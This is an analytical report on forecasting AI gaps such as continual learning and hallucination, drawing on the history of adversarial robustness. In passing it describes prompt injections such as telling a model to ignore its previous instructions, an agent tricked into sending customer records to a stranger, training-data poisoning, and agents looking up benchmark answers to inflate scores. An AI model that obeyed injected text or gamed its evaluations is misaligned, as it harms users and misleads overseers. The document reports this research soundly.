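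LOCA-bench tests whether an agent can work in a long context, which is necessary for learning from that context but isn't the same as learning from it. The best evidence of learning within a session is more recent and comes from GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though each game is short compared with a job.

### Notes outside the model

The second approach saves information outside the model and puts the relevant parts back into the context in later sessions. The saved information may be a full record, a list of lessons or a table of facts. The weakness of this approach is that a person or a program must decide what to save and what to bring back.

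Patel doubts that written notes can pass on a skill. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written instructions to the next student, who has never played. He argues that nobody would learn this way, however good the instructions became. He has also seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary of the session didn't record why they had made it.

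*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested notes against plain history on six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so it helps to remember what the labels mean. Halfway through, the tables get new names, and the agent has to notice that some of what it learned is out of date.

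A strong model could score well on such a test without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question, and compared the average scores:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{experienced}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here *r* is the average score and *r*_max is the highest score the task allows. A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context and no special memory, had a gain of 25.4%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with plain history and 8.6% with a system that maintained a "playbook" of lessons, which cost more than three times as much.

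Saved experience often hurt performance. Agents held on to early mistakes even after feedback had shown they were wrong, and memory systems stored false generalisations. Even the best system learned almost nothing on three of the six kinds of work.

Leaving everything in one history works only if the history is about one subject. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) mixed 301 problems from the same benchmark with 97 customer-service conversations from a bank. Before each problem, a language model chose which of several separate memories to use, or started a new one. The scores below have a maximum of 1.

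| Model | No memory | One shared history | Separate memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.401 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.243 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.213 |

The gain is about 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 27% for Opus 5 when converted roughly to the measure that Asawa and colleagues used. The separate memories also cost about two-thirds less to run than the shared history. This is real progress within a few months, without a new kind of model. But the result may overstate the method's benefit, because Philip and colleagues chose their five types of memory while experimenting on the benchmark that supplied three-quarters of the problems.

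Start-ups are already selling related ideas. Devotion AI Labs is building a small model that learns how a particular company works and rewrites employees' requests before they reach a large, unchanging model. Its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, told Tech.eu (*Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI*, 2026) that he thinks the gap comes mainly from how people design and deploy AI systems and is not necessarily a fundamental limit of their architecture, a view his company's product depends on.

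### Changing the weights

Patel's saxophone student improves because practice changes her brain. The closest equivalent for a language model is updating its weights after deployment, which brings back catastrophic forgetting. According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, researchers mostly use three remedies for this.

- Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. In the two-weight network, replaying the old example would lead to the right answer, 3 and −1. The cost is keeping or recreating the old material.
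- Regularization makes it expensive to move weights that mattered for earlier tasks.
- Dynamic architectures add new capacity for each new skill, so the network keeps growing.

The best-known form of regularization is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017. It trains the network on this loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

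The first term is the ordinary loss on the new task. In the second, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ^old is its value after the old task, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. If the penalty in the two-weight network were as strong as the pull of the new example, the first weight would stop at 2. The old answer would then be 3 instead of 2, and the new one would be 2 instead of 3. A large network has many weights that matter little to any one task, so it can usually find a better compromise, but the conflict gets worse as tasks accumulate.

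Researchers claim progress with several recent methods, but their tests measured quite different things. Google's Nested Learning, from late 2025, updates some parts of a network quickly and others slowly. Google tested a prototype on predicting text, answering common-sense questions and finding a planted sentence in a long document. None of these tests checks whether a model keeps an old skill after learning a new one, and Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results don't resolve forgetting. Researchers at MIT train one copy of a model to match the reasoning of another copy, which acts as its teacher. Geeky Gadgets' *Why AI Models Forget & How MIT Fixed It With Knowledge Retention* reports that this preserves more knowledge than ordinary retraining but needs more computation, so the title overstates the result by calling the problem fixed.

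*In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested forgetting by writing four sets of 500 facts into a model's weights, one set after another. After the fourth, the model had kept 31% of its recall of the first. The method fits its changes into a small space to leave the shipped copy of the model untouched. Each update used about 18% of the space that remained, so twelve updates would use up 90% of the total. Other methods have more room, but 2,000 facts is very little compared with what an employee learns in a year.

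Outside language models, updating the weights has already been useful. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used data from Bosch on 25 product configurations that entered production over five years. The factory could not store all its old sensor readings, so the models that predicted maintenance needs had to learn each new configuration without forgetting the earlier ones. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included a separate model for each configuration. Every task was the same kind of prediction, which probably made this much easier than learning a job.

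Investors expect the approach to work for language models too. Trajectory, which raised $45 million at a $300 million valuation, retrains openly available models on feedback from a customer's experts, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. Noeri raised $110 million about five months after it was founded. Its systems revise their own instructions and tools and retrain some models, with a person approving the changes. Inc. Russia reports that, according to the founders, a small Noeri system beat GPT-5 on one research group's tasks, but that the company has not yet published independent comparisons.

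Even if a continual learning technique worked, companies would have a reason to hesitate before deploying it. Goodhart pointed out that people trust current models partly because they don't change, so whatever worked yesterday should work today. A model that learned from each user would behave differently for each, and a safety test done before release would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves a month later.

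### What kind of advance is needed

Khoja and Hiscott found that long-term memory storage was the only one of the ten abilities they considered on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. They think closing this gap will take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, perhaps lasting weight updates, but probably not a paradigm shift like the invention of the design behind all current language models. They call it the most uncertain of the remaining gaps, but also "not completely opaque", and note that leading companies now give it substantial attention and resources.

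Even if they are right about the size, the breakthrough may not come soon. Patel notes that the recipe behind reasoning models looks simple in hindsight, but it took most of two years to arrive after GPT-4.

Amodei is more optimistic because he places models' in-context learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. He told Patel that models with a context of a million tokens are "very good at learning and adapting within that context", and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the cost of running them. The LOCA-bench results count against his view, at least for models from late 2025, since accuracy collapsed long before Gemini's context window was full. The Meta results support it, because all the learning there took place through the context.

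Patel expects the lack of continual learning to delay most of AI's economic effect. He wrote in June 2025 that if progress stopped then, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, because a model that can't learn his preferences can't replace the people he employs. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, cited by Tech.eu, 80% said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings. This fits Patel's view, but it also fits Amodei's explanation that large companies need time for legal checks, security permissions and reorganisation. Patel replied that an AI should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, since it can read all the company's documents in minutes.

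They also disagree about what to infer from AI developers paying for practice environments that teach models to use particular programs, such as Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not imminent. Amodei answers that the aim isn't to teach every skill. Models trained on a narrow range of text generalised poorly until developers trained them on the whole internet, and he expects broad practice to improve generalisation in the same way. This is a fair reply about general skills, but practice beforehand can't teach a model what a particular employer wants.

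The most pessimistic position is that continual learning is an unsolved problem in basic science, and nobody can predict when it will be solved. People who hold it add that the learning must also be fast, since an employee who needed thousands of examples of each new task would be useless. The other positions tend to overlook this requirement. Models can learn from a few examples in context, but they don't retain what they learn, and lasting weight updates usually need far more examples. Still, after 2026 it is hard to claim that there has been no progress at all, unless only changes to the network itself count.

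### What would show that the gap had closed

Douglas predicted that continual learning would have a satisfying solution in 2026. In December 2026, Tech.eu reported that companies still had to guide models repeatedly, like new employees. Patel's forecast from December 2025 has been more accurate. He expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, with human-level ability taking another 5 to 10 years. Meta's system is called continual learning, although it is a research project.

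Patel also offers a checkable standard. He gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar work. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would.

To test this, a company could start a person and an AI system in the same job on the same day and give them the same feedback. After six months, it would compare the system with a fresh copy of itself, because any improvement might come from a better model released in the meantime rather than from experience. It would also repeat the first day's tests of general ability to check for forgetting. The gap would have closed if the system had improved as much as the person and kept its old skills, without engineers retraining it by hand. The trial should include several jobs, some of them hard to put into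 words, since notes and long contexts have worked best on work that consists of text.

A lower standard would give an earlier date. Someone who only wants a system that gets better at working with one company's database could reasonably say the gap has already partly closed.

No published benchmark is nearly as long as the six-month trial. Asawa and colleagues used sequences of tens of problems each, explaining that longer ones would cost more and be harder to validate. A company can't finish a six-month trial on the day it launches a product, so the first claims to have solved continual learning will probably rest on much shorter tests.

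## Which features the open problems share with adversarial robustness

The argument from precedent works only if the three open gaps resemble adversarial robustness in the ways that kept it unsolved. The history of image classifiers suggested seven such features, and the table shows which of them are present in each of the seven cases. "Quick gains" means the four benchmark abilities that models gained within a few years.

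| Feature | Image classifiers | Jailbreaks | Quick gains | Driving | Hallucination | Long tasks | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case standard | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Opponent who adapts | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Cost in ordinary performance | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Tests that flatter | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
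| Poor returns to scale | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Weak commercial demand | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| No agreed cause | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |

Each "partly" is open to dispute, for these reasons:

- Worst-case standard: Researchers compare cars with human drivers by crashes per million miles, but in November 2026, as CBS News reported, California's motor vehicle department blocked Waymo's cars from freeways after incidents in construction zones. An agent can recover from most mistakes on a long task, but not from deleting the wrong database.
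- Opponent who adapts: Some agents read text written by strangers. Rando and colleagues describe how attackers can corrupt a model through its training data, and a model that learned from its users would take training data from anyone who talked to it.
- Cost in ordinary performance: A chatbot that refuses more attackers tends to refuse more honest users too, though longer reasoning can improve both safety and accuracy. Declining doubtful questions loses a few right answers.
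- Tests that flatter: Automatic judges of jailbreaks make mistakes in both directions. Leaked or guessable answers raised some Winograd and ARC scores. Most hallucination tests ask short questions, most agent tests give clear instructions, and no test of continual learning lasts as long as a job.
- Poor returns to scale: More computing power helps people who attack language models as well as those who defend them. In driving, each extra nine seems to take as much work as the last. Larger models know more facts but aren't clearly better at declining questions. Agents' time horizons have grown quickly, while their scores for consistency have hardly moved.
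- No agreed cause: Vague rules explain some jailbreaks but not all. Researchers wrongly thought that a machine would need common sense to solve Winograd schemas. They still disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task.

### Users who are not looking for failures

A student who asks a chatbot about the French Revolution doesn't keep rewording her question until she gets a wrong date, so she can mostly judge its reliability by its average error rate. She may find the model useful even if it gets 5% of ordinary questions wrong.

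Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their work before it takes effect. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

In image classification, a network's *probabilistic robustness* is the chance that its answer stays the same after a small random change to the picture. This is a milder standard than adversarial robustness, which requires the answer to survive every allowed change. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) describes the milder standard as less conservative and potentially more relevant in practice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training networks to withstand most changes instead of all of them, and notes that control engineers already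 take this approach. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), training on random changes makes a network more robust to random changes but leaves its worst-case robustness near zero.

The milder standard can still be very demanding. American aviation regulators aim for an average of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Chatbots also make expensive mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Rabanser and colleagues report that Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. He sued, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

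### Carlini's argument for the worst case

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini called an adversary "a very good way of getting an estimate of the true worst case", because if a determined attacker can't cause a failure, it won't happen by chance. His example was the worry that a model might happen to discover how to deceive its user.

This argument is strong when failures are rare and serious, because ordinary testing then works very badly. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that the car was safe enough, the company would have to test it for at least 100 million miles.

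The DeepMind researchers then showed how much faster a deliberate search can find failures. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. It fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so a tester who tried 10,000 random starting positions would probably have seen no falls. They then trained a second network to predict falls, using records from earlier in training, when the humanoid fell more often. Starting from the positions this network rated most dangerous, they typically found a fall within about 33 attempts.

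Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that developers usually test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends billions a day. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of catching it, and a billion queries would produce about 10,000 cases.

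Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, offer a partial remedy. They measure the small chance that each test query will produce a bad answer, even if the model usually refuses. The highest chance rises predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

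Carlini's argument doesn't work in reverse, however. When an attacker succeeds, we learn that a failure exists but not how often anyone will run into it by accident. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, a paper that Carlini co-wrote, give a formula that shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose we add random noise to a picture many times and count how often the classifier gets the noisy copies wrong. If a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, the distance from the original picture to the nearest mistake is:

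$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise on each colour value, μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations (−2.33 for 1%). With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest mistake is 0.23 away from the original picture. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away, because the small changes to its 3,072 values add up. An attacker can cause a mistake with a change less than a twentieth the size of random changes that cause one only 1% of the time. The real networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the formula's predictions.

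By the formula, eliminating mistakes within a distance of 0.5 would require the error rate under the same noise to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3.5 million. People who encountered only random noise would be satisfied with a much higher error rate.

Ford and colleagues argue, more hopefully, that deliberate attacks and random errors come from the same fault, so work on one should help with the other. The formula supports them, but reducing random errors helps very little against attacks. Engineers would have to cut random errors by a factor of 35,000 to increase the distance to the nearest mistake from 0.23 to 0.5.

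People who care only about chance failures can still use an adversary to find them, if they correct for its choices. Uesato and colleagues weight each failure by how often its starting position would come up at random. Suppose one trip in 10,000 includes an icy bend, and a tester who drives only on icy bends crashes on 20 of 100 trips. If the car never crashes anywhere else, its ordinary crash rate is 20% of one in 10,000, or one in 50,000 trips.

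The correction requires knowing how often each situation occurs, which is hard for a chatbot because its users keep asking new things. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) adds that no finite number of samples can verify probabilistic robustness, so a tester can only say that a system probably meets the standard.

In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) listed general robustness, robustness against the worst possible attack and robustness against practical attacks as separate aims. For hallucination, most users need general robustness.

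### Agents that do meet opponents

An agent that reads web pages or email takes in text that anyone could have written, and that text may contain prompt injections. Rando and colleagues report that commands as crude as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions often work. Attackers can also hide commands in harmless-looking text or build up to them over several exchanges.

Part of the reliability gap is the robustness problem. An agent might handle 99.9% of ordinary requests correctly and still send a customer's records to a stranger whose email asks in the right words. The 99.9% figure doesn't measure this risk, because the stranger can keep rewriting the email until it works.

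An agent can be very good at its ordinary work and still be tricked. Programs have been far better than people at the board game Go for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. The opponent lost to amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It won by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large group of stones arranged in a loop. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo with it. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the opponent won 72% of the time.

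Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had trained it on examples of the trap, and it no longer lost to the original opponent. With further training, the opponent's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A newly trained attacker then won 81% of its games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, though it did worse when the defender searched further ahead.
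- They replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a different one, which fell for the same kind of trap.

The result is informative because Go lacks several features that might have held image classifiers back. Defending against the trap need not make a program worse at ordinary Go. The rules define success exactly, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The program was already superhuman, and amateurs can easily learn to avoid the trap. An opponent who could keep searching for weaknesses still beat it. Lack of money might also have played a part, since few customers would pay for an unbeatable Go program.

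A Go program has to respond to whatever its opponent plays, but a company can choose what its agent reads and what it may do without permission. Carlini advised his audience to avoid any problem that was "a strict superset of the adversarial example problem". An agent that reads only the company's own files, or that needs approval before it sends out money or data, gives an attacker much less opportunity to do harm. Waymo narrowed its domain in a similar way by starting with easy streets. These restrictions won't work for an assistant whose job is to handle email from strangers. Anyone forecasting when agents will be reliable therefore has to specify whether the agents will read text from strangers.

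### Scale and money

The scaling curve fitted for image classifiers implies that they can't reach human performance on any realistic budget. Nobody has fitted a similar curve for hallucination or long tasks, but hallucination rates and performance on long tasks have both improved a lot within a year or so as companies released new models. Continual learning is closer to the image case, since the clearest progress has come from memory software around the models rather than from the models themselves.

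Rabanser and colleagues dispute the expectation that reliability will arrive automatically with ability. They accept that a model that never makes mistakes is perfectly reliable, but argue that models will stay far from that limit because researchers keep designing harder tests. They are right about work at the edge of what models can do, but many customers want the same task done every week, and success on a fixed task has kept rising.

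The difference in demand is even larger. A company that sells a chatbot can lose customers when it invents facts, whereas hardly anyone lost money when an image classifier was fooled. Researchers did work on image robustness, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay published by FAR.AI, described adversarial robustness as a field with a lot of research attention but only modest progress. Academic interest doesn't come with money for the enormous training runs that a company will fund to please its customers.

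The record on jailbreaks shows that money may not be enough. Companies spent heavily and made their best systems much harder to break, but skilled attackers still broke them. Money seems to help most when no attacker is searching for a way around the improvement.

### Whether today's tests flatter the systems

Early tests of image defences tended to overstate robustness, because a poor search for attacks made a defence look strong. Hallucination tests don't have this problem, because a grader checks each answer against a known fact instead of searching for failures. They can still overstate the reliability of a model that saw the questions in training, or one that answers short questions well but makes mistakes in long reports.

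Agent benchmarks sometimes underrate agents and sometimes overrate them. Other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and when Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, accuracy rose significantly. Agents also sometimes look up a benchmark's answers online, which inflates their scores. Most benchmarks report one score from one run in a fixed environment, while a company's databases and tools change all the time.

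Customers provide a check that image defences never had. Few people used those defences, so errors in the published scores were found only when someone like Carlini attacked them. Millions of people use chatbots, and they would soon notice if a model with an excellent score kept inventing court cases. But most users would never see a failure that happens once in 100,000 queries, and a small test would probably miss it too. For rare failures, a good score today could therefore be as misleading as an early defence's robust accuracy.

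### Which features separate the cases

An opponent who adapts is the only feature fully present in both robustness cases and absent from the quick gains and from driving. The worst-case standard nearly fits the same pattern, and the two usually go together. Weak demand can't be the whole explanation, because companies spent heavily on preventing jailbreaks. The loss of ordinary performance looks less important after the Go experiments. Researchers have known since 1989 why networks forget, but forgetting is still an open problem, so agreement on a cause doesn't guarantee a solution.

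By these features, hallucination is the least like adversarial robustness of the three open problems. Long tasks resemble it mainly where strangers can reach the agent. Continual learning has no significant opponent today, but like adversarial robustness, it benefits little from scale and degrades existing skills.

The list of features came from one failure, adversarial robustness, so it leaves out anything that only the successes had. The quick gains all came on tasks where a program could check the answer. Such a check doesn't seem to be enough against an adversary, because image researchers could also tell immediately whether a label was wrong. Continual learning may be behind partly because nobody can quickly check whether a system has learned a job.

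Seven cases can't establish much, and only four of them can serve as evidence because the other three are the gaps we want to forecast. If a coin toss had decided whether each feature was present in each of those four cases, a given feature would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching the outcomes perfectly, meaning that it was present in the two robustness cases and absent from the other two. With seven features, the chance that at least one would match by luck is 36%. The four cases also aren't independent, because image attacks and jailbreaks are closely related and some of the same people study both.

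The Go result adds some support because Wang and colleagues chose KataGo expecting it to be unusually hard to exploit. An opponent should matter because, when searching for failures, it needs to find only one of those that remain.

The same record also fits the view that poor returns to scale are the real obstacle, because image classifiers had poor returns and the problems that improved quickly did not. If that view is right, continual learning is the most worrying problem, but if the opponent is the real obstacle, agents that read strangers' text are more worrying. Four past cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

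## How much weight the precedent should carry in a forecast

Comparing the features of the two problems can suggest that hallucination will be solved sooner than adversarial robustness, but it doesn't give a probability or a date. To get one, a forecaster has to choose which past cases to count and how much weight to give each. The wording of the forecast matters about as much as either choice.

### Every gap belongs to many classes

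Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a man of 60 will die within ten years. He smokes, he runs marathons, and both his parents lived past 90. Smokers, marathon runners and the children of long-lived parents die at different rates. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*: a case belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one the forecaster uses. The people in a narrower class are more like him, but there are fewer of them to count, and the class that matches him exactly contains only him.

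The open gaps in AI can also be described in several accurate ways that lead to very different base rates. Hallucination, for example, is one of the faults that critics called inherent in neural networks, and several of those faults disappeared within a few years. It is also a case of networks doing well on most inputs and badly on some, as with adversarial examples. And it is a problem in which engineers have to remove the last few per cent of errors, as with self-driving cars.

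One response is to accept that a probability only makes sense relative to a description, and to say "if this is a problem like driving, the chance is such and such", but anyone making a decision still has to pick a description. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the difficulty for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. An insurer can compare its predictions with thousands of deaths among smokers, runners and other large groups, and correct them where they are off. Nobody can do this for continual learning, because the problem will be solved only once, if ever.

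A forecaster in that position can at least combine several reference classes and publish the weights, so that a critic who prefers other weights can recalculate the forecast.

### The cases people remember

Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, observed that when a field moves this quickly, people forget both what they thought was impossible a few years ago and what they thought was about to be solved but still hasn't been. People remember the misses that make a good story, such as the slow progress on adversarial robustness or the beaten forecast for the MATH benchmark. Problems that were half solved, or solved in some cities but not others, are harder to use in an argument.

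The optimists' reference class contains only gaps that closed, so it implies too high a rate of closure, while the pessimists' class implies too low a rate because it contains only gaps that stayed open. If someone had made image classifiers robust in 2019, nobody would now cite them as a warning, and optimists would probably cite them as a gap that closed.

The remedy is to write the list before anyone knows the outcomes, then count every item on it. Carlini started something like this in November 2024. He published about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030, half asking for a probability and half for a range, and promised to email people each year until 2030 to show how their answers were holding up. He wanted questions that events could settle because he had noticed that people with confident opinions about AI usually state them vaguely, as in "AIs can never reason", which is much harder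 to refute than a prediction about beating a person at Go. His list can't supply a base rate for several years, so for now a forecaster has to work with a handful of remembered cases and allow for how people came to remember them.

### A fast class and a slow class

CeSIA's textbook suggests combining forecasts with a *mixture model*, which is a weighted average of the spread of dates from each reference class. The simplest version has two classes. The numbers below are illustrative round figures that roughly agree with the record, and nobody has estimated them from a proper sample.

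A *hazard rate* is the chance per year that a gap still open will close. Give the fast class a rate of 0.5 and the slow class a rate of 0.07. The rate applies continuously, like interest that compounds every day, so a rate of 0.5 produces a 39% chance of closure over a full year, and 0.07 produces just under 7%. The chance that a gap with rate λ is still open after *t* years is:

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

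This is again the law of radioactive decay, which Ord applied to agents' failures, but here the event is a welcome one, the closing of a gap. A fast gap stays open for two years on average, slightly less time than the four benchmarks took. A slow gap stays open for about 14 years on average, slightly less than the 16 years between the first desert race and Waymo's public service in Phoenix.

With equal weights, the chance of closure within three years takes three steps to work out:

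1. A fast gap is still open after three years with probability e^(−1.5), or 0.223, so it closes with probability 77.7%.
2. A slow gap is still open with probability e^(−0.21), or 0.811, so it closes with probability 18.9%.
3. The average of 77.7% and 18.9% is about 48%.

A gap has either the fast rate or the slow rate, never the average, so averaging the two rates first and doing the sum once gives the wrong answer, 57%.

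Now suppose that companies have already worked hard on the gap for four years without closing it. Fast gaps rarely last that long, so this one is probably slow. To find out how probably, multiply each weight by the chance that a gap of that kind would have survived four years, and divide by the total:

$$w_{\text{fast}} = \frac{0.5\,e^{-2}}{0.5\,e^{-2} + 0.5\,e^{-0.28}} = \frac{0.135}{0.135 + 0.756} \approx 0.15$$

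The weight on the fast class has fallen from 50% to about 15%. The chance of closure in the next three years is therefore 0.15 × 77.7% + 0.85 × 18.9%, or about 28%. With only two years of heavy effort, the weight would be 30% and the chance of closure 36%.

The table repeats the calculation with other starting weights. Each cell is the chance of closure in the next three years.

| Years of heavy effort so far | 25% initial weight on fast class | 50% | 75% |
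|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 48% | 63% |
| 2 | 26% | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| 6 | 20% | 23% | 30% |

Someone who thinks hallucination has little in common with adversarial robustness might start at 75%, and a pessimist at 25%. Their forecasts begin 29 points apart and are 17 points apart after four years of effort. With more waiting, the two forecasts would move closer together and approach the slow class's 19%.

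The starting date can matter as much as the weights. If we count from 1989, when catastrophic forgetting was first described, 37 years have passed, which almost completely rules out the fast class for continual learning, and the chance of closure within three years is 19%. If we count from late 2025, by which time Khoja and Hiscott thought that leading companies were giving the problem substantial resources, only one year has passed and the chance is 42%. The later date seems fairer, since engineers could long avoid the problem by retraining. For adversarial robustness, an early date is fairer, because researchers worked on the problem directly from the start.

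The slow rate of 0.07 is also less certain than it looks. A crude estimate divides the number of closures by the total years the gaps were open. Driving had one closure in 16 years, which gives about 0.06. Adding image robustness, which had no closure in 13 years, lowers the rate to about 0.03 and the 28% to 19%. But if forecasters have forgotten gaps that closed at a moderate pace, they should add a third class for them. With a rate of 0.2 for that class and equal weights on all three, the 28% becomes 34%.

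The calculation so far treats a gap as either open or closed, so it ignores evidence from partial progress. Google's models, for example, cut their share of wrong answers on a hard test about eightfold within a year. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a fall happens with 60% of fast gaps that are still open after four years and with 15% of slow ones. Seeing one multiplies the odds that the gap is fast by four, which raises the weight on the fast class from 15% to 42% and the chance of closure within three years from 28% to 43%. Not seeing one lowers that chance to 24%. The 15% figure for slow gaps shouldn't be much smaller, because slow problems can also improve quickly for a while, as image robustness did before 2020.

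A mixture can also be misread, because its midpoint may be an unlikely outcome. In an example from CeSIA's textbook, one method predicts a breakthrough in three to four years and another predicts one in a year and a half to two. The textbook combines them into a forecast of two to three years with a wider margin, but neither method predicts a breakthrough in that period, and a true mixture would put most of the probability on either side of it. Likewise, a gap that has stayed open through four years of effort has an even chance of closing within a little under eight years, but nobody should expect it to close at around eight years. Either it is a fast-closing gap and will close soon, or it is a slow one and could well take fifteen years.

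### What the question counts as a yes

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 30 December 2025) gave an 85% chance that hallucination would be roughly fixed by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance of a major breakthrough in continual learning by the same date. Ren and Khoja both work for an organisation that builds AI benchmarks.

Ren and Khoja's deadline was three years away. On the illustrative rates, even a gap known to be fast has only a 78% chance of closing in that time, so no choice of weights would give their 85% or 80%. Those forecasts imply hazard rates of about 0.63 and 0.54 a year. They may have good technical reasons to expect faster progress than the record suggests, but for hallucination much of the difference could come from the terms of their forecast.

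The hallucination question would resolve as yes if people widely agreed that AI systems connected to the internet almost never make up facts, or if AI systems reliably cited sources from across the internet. It would also resolve as yes if a leading company showed that its latest model hallucinates about a hundredth as often as GPT-4, on the company's internal tests or a good public one. Repeating a claim that was widely considered credible but later proves wrong doesn't count as a hallucination.

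A forecast that can come true in several ways should have a higher probability than any one of them. If three independent routes each had a 40% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The real routes overlap, so the gain is smaller. For the third route, Ren and Khoja set no minimum for how many questions the model must still answer, so a model that declined nearly everything could pass.

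The precedent's weight depends most on how the question treats attackers. The answer can still be yes if experts can make a system hallucinate with specially crafted inputs, which Ren and Khoja compare to jailbreaks, as long as most everyday users can't. This exception removes the opponent who adapts, the feature that best separated the slow cases from the quick ones. Without it, the closest precedent would be jailbreaking, where skilled attackers still succeed. A person could reasonably give 85% to the question as written and 10% to a stricter version without the exception.

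Another of Ren and Khoja's questions does let people search for failures. It concerns the touch-move rule in chess, which requires a player who deliberately touches a piece to move it. The question resolves yes if a system can judge from video whether a player broke the rule about as reliably as a careful person, after testers or the public have had ample opportunity to look for real games that it gets wrong. Ren and Khoja gave this a 40% chance by the end of 2026. The deadline was much closer and the task involves video, so the search explains at most part of the lower probability.

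For continual learning, they require a system that learns over weeks from its mistakes and from written feedback, and generally doesn't repeat those mistakes. It must also score at least 8 out of 10 for long-term memory storage on the definition of human-level AI that Khoja and Hiscott used. Patel, whose standard was six months in any white-collar job, gave an even chance of reaching it by 2032. Both forecasts could be right if a system that can learn over a few weeks arrives in 2028 and one that learns like an employee arrives some years later.

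Even skilled forecasters change their answers when the words change. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a four-month tournament for 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with strong records on short-term questions. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares the answers to several questions about powerful AI:

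| What the superforecasters predicted | Median answer |
|---|---|
| When one system will pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old video game quickly | 2060 |
| Chance by 2070 of cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change | 13% |
| Chance by 2070 of "transformative AI", meaning a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year | 3.8% |

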